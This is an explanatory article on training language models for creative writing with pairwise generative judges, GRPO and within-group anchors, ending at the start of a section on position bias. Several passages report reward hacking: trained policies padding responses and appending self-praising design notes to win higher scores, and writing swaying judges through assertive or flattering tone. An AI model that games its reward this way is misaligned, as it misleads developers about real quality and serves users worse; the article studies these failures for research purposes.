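# Pairwise generative reward models and within-group anchors for training language models on creative writing

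## Why is creative writing hard to reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, some procedure grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. Developers use it to make language models follow instructions and, more recently, to make them better at mathematics and programming. Creative writing is harder to reward because no program can grade a poem the way it can grade the answer to an arithmetic problem.

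One way around this difficulty is to have a second language model grade the writing. In one version, the grader reads two attempts that the model in training has just made at the same prompt, explains its view of them and picks the better one. One attempt serves as the reference that the other has to beat. A team at Alibaba published the main example, a system called Writing-Zero, in May 2025.

### A sum and a farewell card

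When a model is asked for 17 × 24, a few lines of code can find the final number in its response and compare it with the right answer, 408. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes such a rule as a reward of +1 for a match and −1 for anything else, so the response's charm, length and confidence don't affect the reward. Researchers call tasks of this kind verifiable.

A Chinese test prompt in the same paper asks for the text of a farewell card for a cat that has kept its owner company for 15 years. The card should convey how deep their bond is. Software can check a little of this, such as whether the text mentions the 15 years or fits on a card. In *RLMR* (2025), another training method for creative writing, a language model turns a prompt's explicit requirements into a checklist, and a response passes only if it meets every item. But a card can pass every item and still be lifeless.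 One of the Alibaba team's sample cards contains the thought that fifteen years is long enough for a sapling to become a tree. Some grieving owners would find that moving and others stock, and there is no reference answer that could show which judgment is correct.

Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from mathematics and code, through questions with looser reference answers, to creative writing and open conversation.

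### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The model being trained is called the policy, and the responses it samples for one prompt in one training step are called a group.

Each response in the group receives a reward. From the rewards the algorithm works out an advantage for each response, a signed number that expresses how much better or worse than average it was. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, builds his account of the update on a single proportionality, which in words comes to this:

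change in the model's parameters ∝ advantage × direction that makes the response more probable

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm repeats this step over thousands of batches or more.

The loop never shows the model a better card than the ones it wrote itself. It only shifts probability towards the higher-scoring texts among those the model can already produce, so the result depends heavily on where the scores come from. The rule can score answers to 17 × 24, but scores for the card ultimately have to come from people, who cannot read every sample in a run of that size. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use it to grade as many responses as the run requires.

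### Turning preferences into a number

Reward models are usually trained on human choices, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A scalar reward model learns from many such choices to score each response with a single number. In the standard design Lambert describes, it is a language model with an extra layer that outputs the score after the last token of the response. *RLMR* trained its scalar reward model on 200,000 samples, each with a prompt and two responses, and asked people to choose by quality, adherence to the request, style and experience.

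The people in this procedure never supply a number, only a winner. The bridge from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength r. As *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out, the probability that A beats B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

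Two cards with equal scores each win half the time. A card that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Only differences enter the formula, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102. A score of 7.2 for a farewell card therefore means nothing by itself. Because the formula sets no zero point, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had to set one by shifting the scores until answers written by its human labellers averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility and recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back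 from training and on its downstream effects.

The same work points out that Bradley–Terry treats human values as a single number for convenience, not because they really are one. This simplification loses information about preferences in writing. If half of all readers prefer a funny card and half prefer a solemn one, the model scores the two cards equally, as it would two cards that everybody finds equally dull. It also cannot represent a cycle in which card A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which may happen when different qualities stand out in different pairs. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Open Rubric System*, a later paper from the Alibaba group, that scalar reward models reduce many-sided preferences to one opaque score.

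Even choices between responses are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers, who judged responses to a broad mix of requests, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which OpenAI considered high.

### Judges that write

A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text. Lambert's example prompt has a model act as an impartial judge, compare two answers, briefly explain its judgement and end with the winner's letter. Developers can use an off-the-shelf model or train one for the purpose.

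Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, classify judges by how they produce a reward and by how they score responses. A scalar judge outputs only a number, a semi-scalar judge writes a critique and outputs a separate number, and a generative judge writes a critique from which software extracts the reward. A pointwise judge gives each response its own score, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. A generative judge can do either. Liu and colleagues built one that can read several responses at once, but they class it as pointwise because it still gives each response its own score from 1 to 10.

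Generative judges are attractive for writing because their critiques can mention specific features of a text. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a generative judge for stories, argues that scores and bare preferences leave out why one story is better than another. A developer can read a written reason and disagree with it. The verdict can still be wrong, though, and Lambert notes that generative judges have tended to do worse than the older kind of reward model on tests of reward models.

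Pairwise judging also creates a practical problem, because the training loop needs a reward for every response and a pairwise judge cannot grade a single response in isolation. The judge has to compare each response with a second text, called the anchor. *Writing-RL* (2025), a method for long-form writing, uses a high-quality reference text as the anchor.

### What the update does with the scores

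Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm from which much of this work starts. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The algorithm commonly in use before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the additional model and takes the average reward of the group as its yardstick:

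advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four farewell cards and a scalar reward model scores them 2, 5, 6 and 9. The mean score is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5.

| Card | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| B | 5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | 6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| D | 9 | +3.5 | +1.4 |

The update makes D much more likely and A much less likely, and barely changes the likelihood of B and C. Adding 100 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged, which suits a reward model whose scores have no fixed zero. *DeepSeekMath* makes the related point that a group-relative advantage suits reward models because they learn from comparisons.

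Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can amplify noise. If the four scores were 5.02, 5.05, 5.06 and 5.09, the advantages would again be −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. In mathematics, where the rule returns either +1 or −1, two rewards differ only when one answer is right and the other wrong. With a learned score for writing, a gap of a few hundredths may be noise, but GRPO still turns it into a full-sized update.

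GRPO in this form also gives every token of a response the same advantage. If card D scored 9 because of one fine image in the second line, its weaker lines also receive the advantage of +1.4.

### When the score rises and the writing does not

Suppose card D earned its 9 because it ended with a paragraph praising how sensitively it had captured the owner's grief. The update would also make such paragraphs more common in later groups. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving the quality that the reward is meant to measure.

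Jia and colleagues (2025) name two forms of reward hacking that are typical of writing. Reward models often give longer responses higher scores, so the policy becomes wordy. They may also favour responses that append justification or self-praise, so the policy learns to add it. Both can be called length hacking. In the farewell card example, the team's model trained with a scalar reward model wrote four alternative cards in different styles, followed by a list of design notes. These explained, among other things, that calling the cat a family member and a "spirit of time" lifted it above the category of pet. The owner had not asked for alternatives or notes. The model trained with the pairwise judge wrote a single card, but also explained its design in five numbered points.

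Developers usually penalize the policy for drifting too far from the model it started as. This helps, but it does not fix the reward model's flaws. A judge that writes out its reasoning is also open to the same problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models against generative judges that compare pairs, and tracked progress with a larger, separate judge. In one run, with a judge that reasons before its verdict, the policy's Elo rating (a measure of relative strength borrowed from chess) peaked at 803 under the larger judge and had dropped to 501 by step 460. This suggests that further training against a judge can undo earlier gains. It does not prove that human readers would have liked the later stories less, because the larger judge is itself a model, trained on votes on Reddit stories.

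### How the pieces came together

The parts of this method were developed before they were used for creative writing. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the one they preferred. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward function to these choices, allowing for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. In 2022, the InstructGPT team applied the same approach to a general assistant. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and rankings, and the team trained a scalar reward model on the rankings and used it to train the policy. GRPO followed in February 2024, for problems with a right or wrong final answer.

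In April 2025 Liu and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, introduced self-principled critique tuning, which trains a judge to write principles suited to the request, then a critique that applies them, then the scores. A month later, *Writing-Zero* adapted that kind of judge to compare pairs of creative texts. It combined the judge with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), a variant of GRPO in which a randomly chosen member of the group serves as the anchor for the rest. Other papers have since used pairwise generative judges for writing, including *UniCreative* (2026), which gives resistance to verbosity as one of its reasons.

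The case for the method depends on three questions. The first is whether a judge that compares two texts matches human taste more reliably than one that scores each text alone. The second is whether comparison actually stops the padding, since a pairwise judge might also prefer a longer card with a flattering note at the end. The third is what the policy learns from a peer anchor, which is drawn from the same group as the responses it is compared with. A middling card beats a weak anchor and loses to a strong one, so its reward depends on which anchor happens to be drawn.

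## Is comparing two texts more reliable than scoring one?

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime. People say which of two items has more of a quality, and a statistical model estimates from many such choices how far apart the items are. In Thurstone's model, the impression an item makes on a person varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, so the closer two items are, the more often their order reverses. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but uses a slightly different curve to convert the distance between two items into the probability of choosing each one.

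Education researchers later brought the method into schools under the name of comparative judgement. Teachers read pairs of essays and pick the better one in each, and software turns their choices into a scale. They don't have to apply a marking scheme consistently across hundreds of essays. But the scale is reliable because it combines many comparisons of each essay, made by several teachers. In reinforcement learning, a response may get its reward from one comparison by one model, so the method's success in schools doesn't settle whether it works for training.

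### The case for comparison

A judge that scores texts one at a time has to use a consistent scale. A 7 for a farewell card should mean the same today as it did yesterday and, if a developer pools scores across prompts, the same as a 7 for a sonnet. Picking the better of two cards doesn't require such a scale.

Scores can also be too coarse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had language models score responses from 1 to 9 and took the most probable score as the judgement. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning, GPT-4o gave both responses in a pair the same score 17% of the time, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so 35% of the time. When two farewell cards tie, their scores give the training algorithm no basis for preferring either, whereas asking the judge which card is better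 usually produces an answer.

A language model judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and these probabilities can favor one text even when the two scores tie. Suppose it puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for one card, and 60% on a 7 and 40% on a 6 for the other. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Wang and colleagues used such averages to identify the better response in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's.

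Averaging therefore closes much of the gap between scoring and comparing. GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0% with the most probable score, 88.0% with the average score and 90.5% when it named the better response directly. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.2% to 79.3% with averaging, but reached only 74.2% at best when it had to name the better response. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be fairly powerful to make use of the second text. The argument from ties doesn't apply to scalar reward models, because their scores are continuous and two texts will almost never get the same one.

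The remaining argument is that a judge reading both texts can see how they differ. If two cards both mention the 15 years but only one describes something the cat used to do, a judge comparing them can see what the plainer card lacks, while a judge scoring that card alone would have to notice the omission unaided. But comparing texts also draws attention to differences that shouldn't count, such as a more confident tone.

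### What a difference cancels

A simple model helps to separate these arguments. Suppose that each score a judge gives is a sum of three parts:

score = quality + prompt offset + call noise

Quality is what the developer wants to measure. The prompt offset is how generous or strict the judge is towards everything written for a given prompt. Call noise is the part of the score that would change if the same judge scored the same text again.

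Take two farewell cards with qualities of 6 and 7. The judge is generous about grieving pet owners and adds 1.5 to both. Noise adds 0.3 to the weaker card and takes 0.4 from the stronger one, so the scores are 7.8 and 8.1. Subtracting one from the other gives:

score A − score B = (quality A − quality B) + (noise A − noise B)

The offset cancels out, leaving a difference of 0.3, which is the real lead of 1.0 minus 0.7 of unlucky noise. A comparison removes the judge's generosity in the same way, because that generosity applies to both cards.

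But GRPO already does this when it subtracts the group mean:

score − group mean = (quality − mean quality) + (noise − mean noise)

Subtracting the group's mean score removes any offset that the responses share. A scalar reward model that overrates every response to a prompt about cats by the same amount therefore doesn't distort comparisons within that group. If a judge spreads its scores twice as widely on one prompt as on another, dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference.

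The most familiar argument for comparison, that it needs no stable absolute scale, is therefore weak for GRPO. A stable scale matters when someone uses scores across prompts, for example to keep only the texts that score above 8. Within a group, comparing two texts is better than scoring them separately only if it resolves smaller differences or is less noisy. If the noise in each separate score has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, so a single comparison only needs to be less noisy than that.

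### Scores that drift and rankings that hold

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) shows the offset across languages. The study tested eight evaluators on the same requests and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four were scalar reward models and four were language models that scored responses from 1 to 5. The language models' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew, tended to get higher scores than English, French or Italian.

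Yet the evaluators still usually ranked the better response above the worse one, often in more than 90% of pairs. One reward model scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, but it ranked the good answer higher in both languages. When the researchers applied one acceptance threshold to all languages, the share of responses that passed differed by as much as 43 percentage points between languages.

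The reward models in the study scored each response alone, and their pairwise accuracy comes from comparing two of those scores. The result shows that subtracting one score from the other removes any offset they share, which subtracting the group mean in GRPO would also do. It does not show whether pairwise judging, where a judge reads both responses together, does better.

In the study, correcting each language by a fixed amount narrowed the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Once each language's average was removed, 18.8% of the remaining variation came from particular items scoring differently in particular languages, which the simple model leaves out and no fixed correction can remove. The group mean also cancels an offset only if every response in the group shares it. If a policy could answer in either English or Hindi, the Hindi responses might earn higher rewards for the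 language alone.

True pairwise judges also have trouble with mixed languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges tended to prefer the English one. Even when both answers were in the same language, accuracy was higher for European languages than for African ones.

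### Better order or better placement?

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested whether comparison also gives a better ordering when a judge has to rank many texts. They used 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o-mini read each title and abstract and rated the paper from 1 to 10. In a separate run, it compared the papers in pairs, with about ten comparisons per paper, and Huang and Zhou converted the results into Elo ratings.

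The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores, where 1 means identical order, was 0.422 for direct rating and 0.410 for Elo. The difference was well within sampling error.

The two methods placed the papers very differently on the scale. Direct rating put 97% of them between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Huang and Zhou then repeated the comparison on all 11,513 scored submissions, adjusting each method's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers had. Direct rating now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did, but agreement was poor for both. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.112 for direct rating and 0.079 for Elo.

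So Elo's apparent advantage in judgement came mostly from better placement of its scores on the 1–10 scale, partly because of how the researchers stretched the ratings to fit that scale. GRPO ignores this placement, so the advantage that made Elo look so much better at rejecting papers would not help a training run.

Direct rating also made better use of computation. The 1,160 comparisons amount to five calls per paper. When the researchers used the same number of calls to rate each paper five times and averaged the ratings, direct rating's correlation rose from 0.396 to 0.482, well above Elo's 0.410. Averaging is the obvious way to reduce noise from individual calls, so any claim that comparison is less noisy should first be tested against averaged ratings.

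This result has limits. Papers on different subjects vary more than several cards by one model for one cat. Direct rating gave 87 of the 232 papers the same top score, and ties would probably be even more common among near-identical cards. The result also depended on the judge, and none of the methods did well on all three judge models tested. It depended on the target too, since Elo tracked later citations better than direct rating did (0.308 against 0.238) among the 126 papers with usable citation data. Still, the result is a reason not to credit comparison with an improvement that a simple rescaling can match.

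### How noisy is a comparison?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured call noise directly by asking the same question repeatedly. The test covered 29 tasks, including writing, coding and reasoning, with two good responses for each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each pair 50 times and also scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the most common verdict for that pair. About half the tasks gave nearly the same result every time, but in 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts disagreed with the most common one. These unstable tasks were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. Setting the judges to choose their most probable output each time reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

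Scored separately, the two responses received similar average scores, with a mean gap of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice creates apparent quality differences where none exist.

The data don't quite support that claim. It rests on a statistical test of whether one set of 29 responses scored higher overall than the other. If the first set's responses are clearly better on some tasks and clearly worse on others, the test finds no overall difference, even though every comparison has a right answer. The judges could also declare a tie, so the choice was not entirely forced.

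By a rough calculation from the study's own figures, comparing two responses once was much more repeatable than scoring each once. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85, more than twice the larger of the two gaps. If this noise follows a bell curve, scoring each response once would put a pair in its long-run order only about 59% of the time at a gap of 0.19, and 66% at a gap of 0.36. A single comparison matched the majority of 50 comparisons 86.6% of the time.

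However, repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. A judge that always picks the longer card would give the same verdict every time. Yagubyan had no human verdicts on these pairs, and some of the patterns in the repeated verdicts were suspicious. GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 72% of the tasks, which the paper treats as a bias towards the response shown first. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every response A, so it may have preferred its own style, as the paper acknowledges. The two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

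### When a surface feature decides

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against pairwise judging. Its experiment added irrelevant features to responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions answered by several models. A judge first chose the better of two responses. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts, and the judge chose again.

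Four open models served as judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. When they compared the responses directly, the rewrite reversed about 35% of their preferences. When they scored each response alone from 1 to 7, it reversed about 9%. The gap was nearly the same for all three kinds of rewrite, and the larger judges were no more resistant to the rewrites than the smaller ones. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for either position cannot explain the gap.

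On open-ended questions, the rewrite might really have been better, so a second test used formatting instructions that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs with certain keywords. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, and the judge had to assess only whether they had, so the right verdict was a tie. When judges scored the responses separately, they gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. In direct comparison, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs and leaned towards the responses with the planted features.

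Scoring could be this steady if it gave every response the same score, so Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one response broke one, two or three of the instructions. Both methods usually found the better response when the tone was neutral. When the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of scoring hardly changed.

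Tone is irrelevant to whether a response has three paragraphs, so the experiment differs from creative writing, where a judge has to consider tone because it is a large part of whether, say, a farewell card is good. The judges also gave their verdicts without first writing a critique, and the paper leaves open whether explanations would help. The same mechanism probably applies to creative writing, though. When two texts are equal on the criterion, a judge comparing them decides based on some other difference.

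Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive, and the models rose sharply under pairwise judging. This weakness matters more in training than in a one-off test, because a policy trained with reinforcement learning has thousands of steps in which to learn the same trick on its own.

### How often do readers agree?

How reliable a judge of creative writing can be depends partly on how much readers agree, because no judge can match every reader when readers disagree.

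Human agreement varies widely on general tasks. Yagubyan cites figures from earlier work, including 81% for MT-Bench and 66% for Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers. For subjective judgements of generated text, earlier work reports kappas between 0.3 and 0.6, which is well above chance but far from full agreement.

How closely people agree when they compare creative writing seems to depend on who is judging. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) cite psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poems and prose. Their own study with ordinary readers found much weaker preferences. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked the stories with a scalar reward model and kept the highest- and lowest-ranked story for each prompt. Then 46 British and American crowd workers compared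 the stories in each pair, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair.

Of the 64 stories in each ranking, the crowd workers chose the one the reward model ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41% of the time. Stories in a training group are usually closer together than that. If every pair had split this way, two readers picked at random would have agreed only about half the time. But the average could also hide pairs on which readers agreed strongly, some with the model and some against it. The study doesn't show whether the readers disagreed with one another or with the reward model. Either way, it suggests that differences between one model's samples for the same prompt are hard to judge.

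### Judges on creative writing

*LitBench* also contains the most direct test of whether comparing stories is more reliable than scoring them one at a time. Fein and colleagues collected pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users write to prompts and vote on the results. They kept 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training. The winning story had to have clearly more votes and to have been posted later, so that it could not have won just by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter one.

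LitBench trained two kinds of judge on the same data. The scalar reward models scored each story alone, while the generative ones read both stories and picked the better one. The best of each kind agreed with the Reddit votes 78% of the time, so reading the two stories together did not improve accuracy. The best judge not trained on this data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read both stories, explained its choice and reached 73%.

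Accuracy fell to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained a generative judge to reason before its verdict, using explanations written by GPT-4.1. They suggest that reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality. The judge may also have learned to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations rather than to find reasons that predict what readers like. A judge trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for correct verdicts could behave differently.

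*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, seems at first to show the opposite. Its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed responses with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that judges had to rely on creativity, style and feeling. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. According to the abstract, generative reward models that reason before judging reached 81.8%.

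That figure is for one model in one language. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average over all three models and both languages is about 65%. That is still better than the scalar models, but by 12 points instead of 29. The results table may also contain a mistake, since two unrelated scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other.

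The comparison is also uneven because none of the four scalar models was built for creative writing, and one was built for mathematics. Their failure shows that a general reward model may capture little about style, but *LitBench* shows that a scalar model trained on stories can do far better on stories. Untrained judges also did poorly when they compared texts. Fourteen language models, including leading models of 2025, read both texts and chose the more creative, stylish and moving one. They averaged 53.9%, and the best of them reached 68.7% in English.

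| Test set | Judge | Texts read at once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Best scalar model, trained on stories | One | 78% |
| LitBench | Best generative model, trained on stories, verdict only | Two | 78% |
| LitBench | Generative model, trained on stories, reasoning first | Two | 72% |
| LitBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no special training | Two | 73% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Four scalar models | One | 52.7% on average |
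| WritingPreferenceBench | Three generative reward models | Two | 50.3% to 81.8% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Fourteen language models, no special training | Two | 53.9% on average |

The two test sets measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Reddit votes reflect what a particular crowd enjoys, often a twist or a joke. For WritingPreferenceBench, 11 trained annotators scored texts from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the order. Its preference labels therefore come from scores of individual texts. This filter also removed many pairs that readers would disagree on, and such pairs are common in training.

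Newer tests have not settled which kind of judge is more reliable. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of long answers, including writing, scalar models took most of the top places overall, while generative models did better on reasoning. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to improve generative judges, runs every *LitBench* pair in both orders and averages the accuracy. A pairwise judge needs this precaution because its verdict can depend on which story comes first, a problem that does not arise when a judge scores stories one at a time.

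### When comparison helps

Comparison is most useful when a capable judge gives coarse scores and the two texts differ in ways that matter. On RewardBench, GPT-4o still gained from comparison after averaging had resolved many of its ties. For example, if one farewell card mentions the cat's habits and the other could be about any pet, a good judge may detect the difference when comparing them, even if it would give each card an 8 when scoring them separately.

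It is most dangerous when the texts are nearly equal in quality but differ on the surface. The earlier model can be adapted to show why:

verdict depends on: quality difference + surface difference × judge's weakness for it + noise

A large quality difference outweighs the other two terms, but as it shrinks, those terms determine the result. The planted-feature experiment fits this pattern, since an assertive tone did the most damage when the faulty response broke only one or two instructions. In such cases, a coarse score would often produce a tie and leave the policy unchanged. A comparison nearly always produces a winner, so the policy update reinforces a confident tone even when the preference for it is slight.

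Training groups contain many such cases, because their responses come from the same policy and answer the same prompt. Comparison gives the algorithm a signal where scoring might give none, but its usefulness depends on how the judge was trained and how it handles equally good texts. *LitBench* suggests that training on readers' choices matters more than the form of the judge. A fair test would take several samples from one policy, collect human choices between them, and compare a pairwise judge with the same model's averaged scores, using the same number of calls for each. None of the creative writing studies described here did that.

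## How is a pairwise judge for writing built and trained?

A pairwise judge for writing usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers can give it careful instructions without training it further, train it to imitate good critiques, or reward it for picking the texts that people picked. Jia and colleagues trained the judge for Writing-Zero by imitation and then by reward. They started from Qwen3-32B-Base, an open 32-billion-parameter model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant.

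The judge is trained in two steps. It first learns to imitate sample critiques, then writes its own and earns a reward whenever its verdict matches a known preference. Both steps come from self-principled critique tuning, which Liu and colleagues had developed for all kinds of requests. In this method, a judge writes its principles before its critique. Jia and colleagues limited their judge to comparing exactly two responses at a time, which they found simpler to train and more accurate. They used it only for writing, because a rule can grade tasks that have a right answer.

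### What the judge writes

The judge follows a long template and first classifies the request. The template supplies four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness), and the judge adds others specific to the request. It discusses both responses under each criterion, assigns the criteria weights that total 100%, scores each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion and calculates a weighted average. The last line contains two numbers between 0 and 10, which software extracts as the verdict. These can be decimals, whereas Liu and colleagues' judge gave whole numbers, so ties should be rarer.

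Jia and colleagues published one complete verdict. The prompt describes two ants trying to get past a wall to find food. One keeps climbing and falling off, while the other walks round it and eats. The prompt asks for an essay of at least 800 characters on what this suggests. One response discusses perseverance and ingenuity, while the other argues that the process matters more than the result and never mentions the ants. The judge added six criteria: grasp of the theme, argument, supporting material, language, meeting the essay's requirements and originality. It gave the first essay 9.54 and the second 4.5.

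The verdict is reasonable, but the scoring has errors. The four general criteria received 55% of the weight, and four of the judge's own criteria shared the other 45%. The judge scored the essays 8 and 6 for originality but gave originality no weight. It also scored the essay's requirements without weighting them. The first essay's weighted scores add up to 9.55, not 9.54. These errors don't affect the verdict here because one essay ignored the prompt, but a forgotten criterion could decide a closer comparison, such as one between two farewell cards scored 7.5 and 7.4.

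### From 200,000 pairs to 1,000 examples

Alibaba had about 200,000 preference pairs, including about 30,000 for writing. Jia and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on the whole collection and used it to rescore the writing pairs. They kept about 10,000 pairs in which the preferred response scored high and well above the rejected one.

This filter probably removes many mistakes, since a pair may be mislabeled if the scalar model strongly disagrees with the human choice. But it also removes pairs in which people saw something the scalar model doesn't capture, and a new kind of judge could learn the most from those pairs. The filter can also pass on the scalar model's biases. If the model overrates long responses, pairs in which people preferred a long response are more likely to be kept.

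The next step was a cold start, a short round of imitation that teaches the model the basics of the task before reinforcement learning begins. Jia and colleagues took 1,000 of the filtered pairs and made 2,000 prompts by presenting each pair in both orders. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote principles and a critique for every prompt. It scored the first response higher about 60% of the time, although the preferred response came first in exactly half the prompts. The team kept a pair only if Claude had picked the preferred response in both orders. Half the pairs passed, which left 1,000 examples, counting both orders. The team then trained the base model on these examples for one pass.

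Those figures give a rough idea of how hard the filtered pairs were. Claude preferred the first response 60% of the time, so it must have picked whichever response came first, in both orders, on at least a fifth of the pairs. On each of those pairs, it was right in one of the two orders. It was right in both orders on half of all the pairs, so its overall accuracy was about 60% or more. Its accuracy on the team's two writing test sets was only 53.0% and 46.8%, so the scalar model's filter seems to have selected fairly easy pairs. The responses in a training group all come from one policy and are likely to be harder to tell apart.

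### Rewarding a correct verdict

During reinforcement learning, the judge is the model being trained. It writes a group of critiques for the same pair of texts, a rule gives each critique a reward, and GRPO makes the critiques with higher rewards more likely. The rule can be simple because the right answer is the response that people preferred, which is already known.

A critique receives an accuracy reward of +1 if it gives the preferred response the higher score, −1 if it gives it the lower score, and 0 for a tie. It receives a separate format reward of +1 if both scores are between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise. Neither reward depends on the reasoning. A judge that picks the right response for a bad reason is rewarded as much as one that picks it for a good reason, so the critique is weak evidence of why the judge decided as it did.

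Jia and colleagues found that the judge had trouble with texts that differed only slightly, and they changed the accuracy reward to push it towards clearer distinctions. A correct verdict now earns the full +1 only if the scores are at least 2 points apart. Below that threshold, the reward shrinks in proportion:

accuracy reward = score gap / 2

If the judge gives the preferred card 7.5 and the other 6.9, the gap is 0.6 and the reward is 0.3.

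| Score of preferred card | Score of rejected card | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 6.5 | +1 |
| 7.5 | 6.9 | +0.3 |
| 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 6.9 | 7.5 | −1 |
| 6.5 | 9.0 | −1 |

Unlike the reward for a correct verdict, the penalty for a wrong one does not shrink when the gap is narrow, so the judge gains nothing by being cautious. If it has a 70% chance of being right about a pair, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.09 with a gap of 0.6, and 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 with a gap of 2 or more. A wide gap gives the higher expected reward at any level of confidence. A tie earns 0, so a wide-gap guess is better whenever the judge has more than a 50% chance of being right.

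The rule thus trains the judge to give scores that look confident, so a gap of 2 points doesn't necessarily reflect high confidence. This does limited harm in Writing-Zero, because the policy's reward depends only on which score is higher. But a developer who wanted to use the gap to measure confidence, for instance to discard doubtful comparisons, would need a different rule.

### Correcting for position

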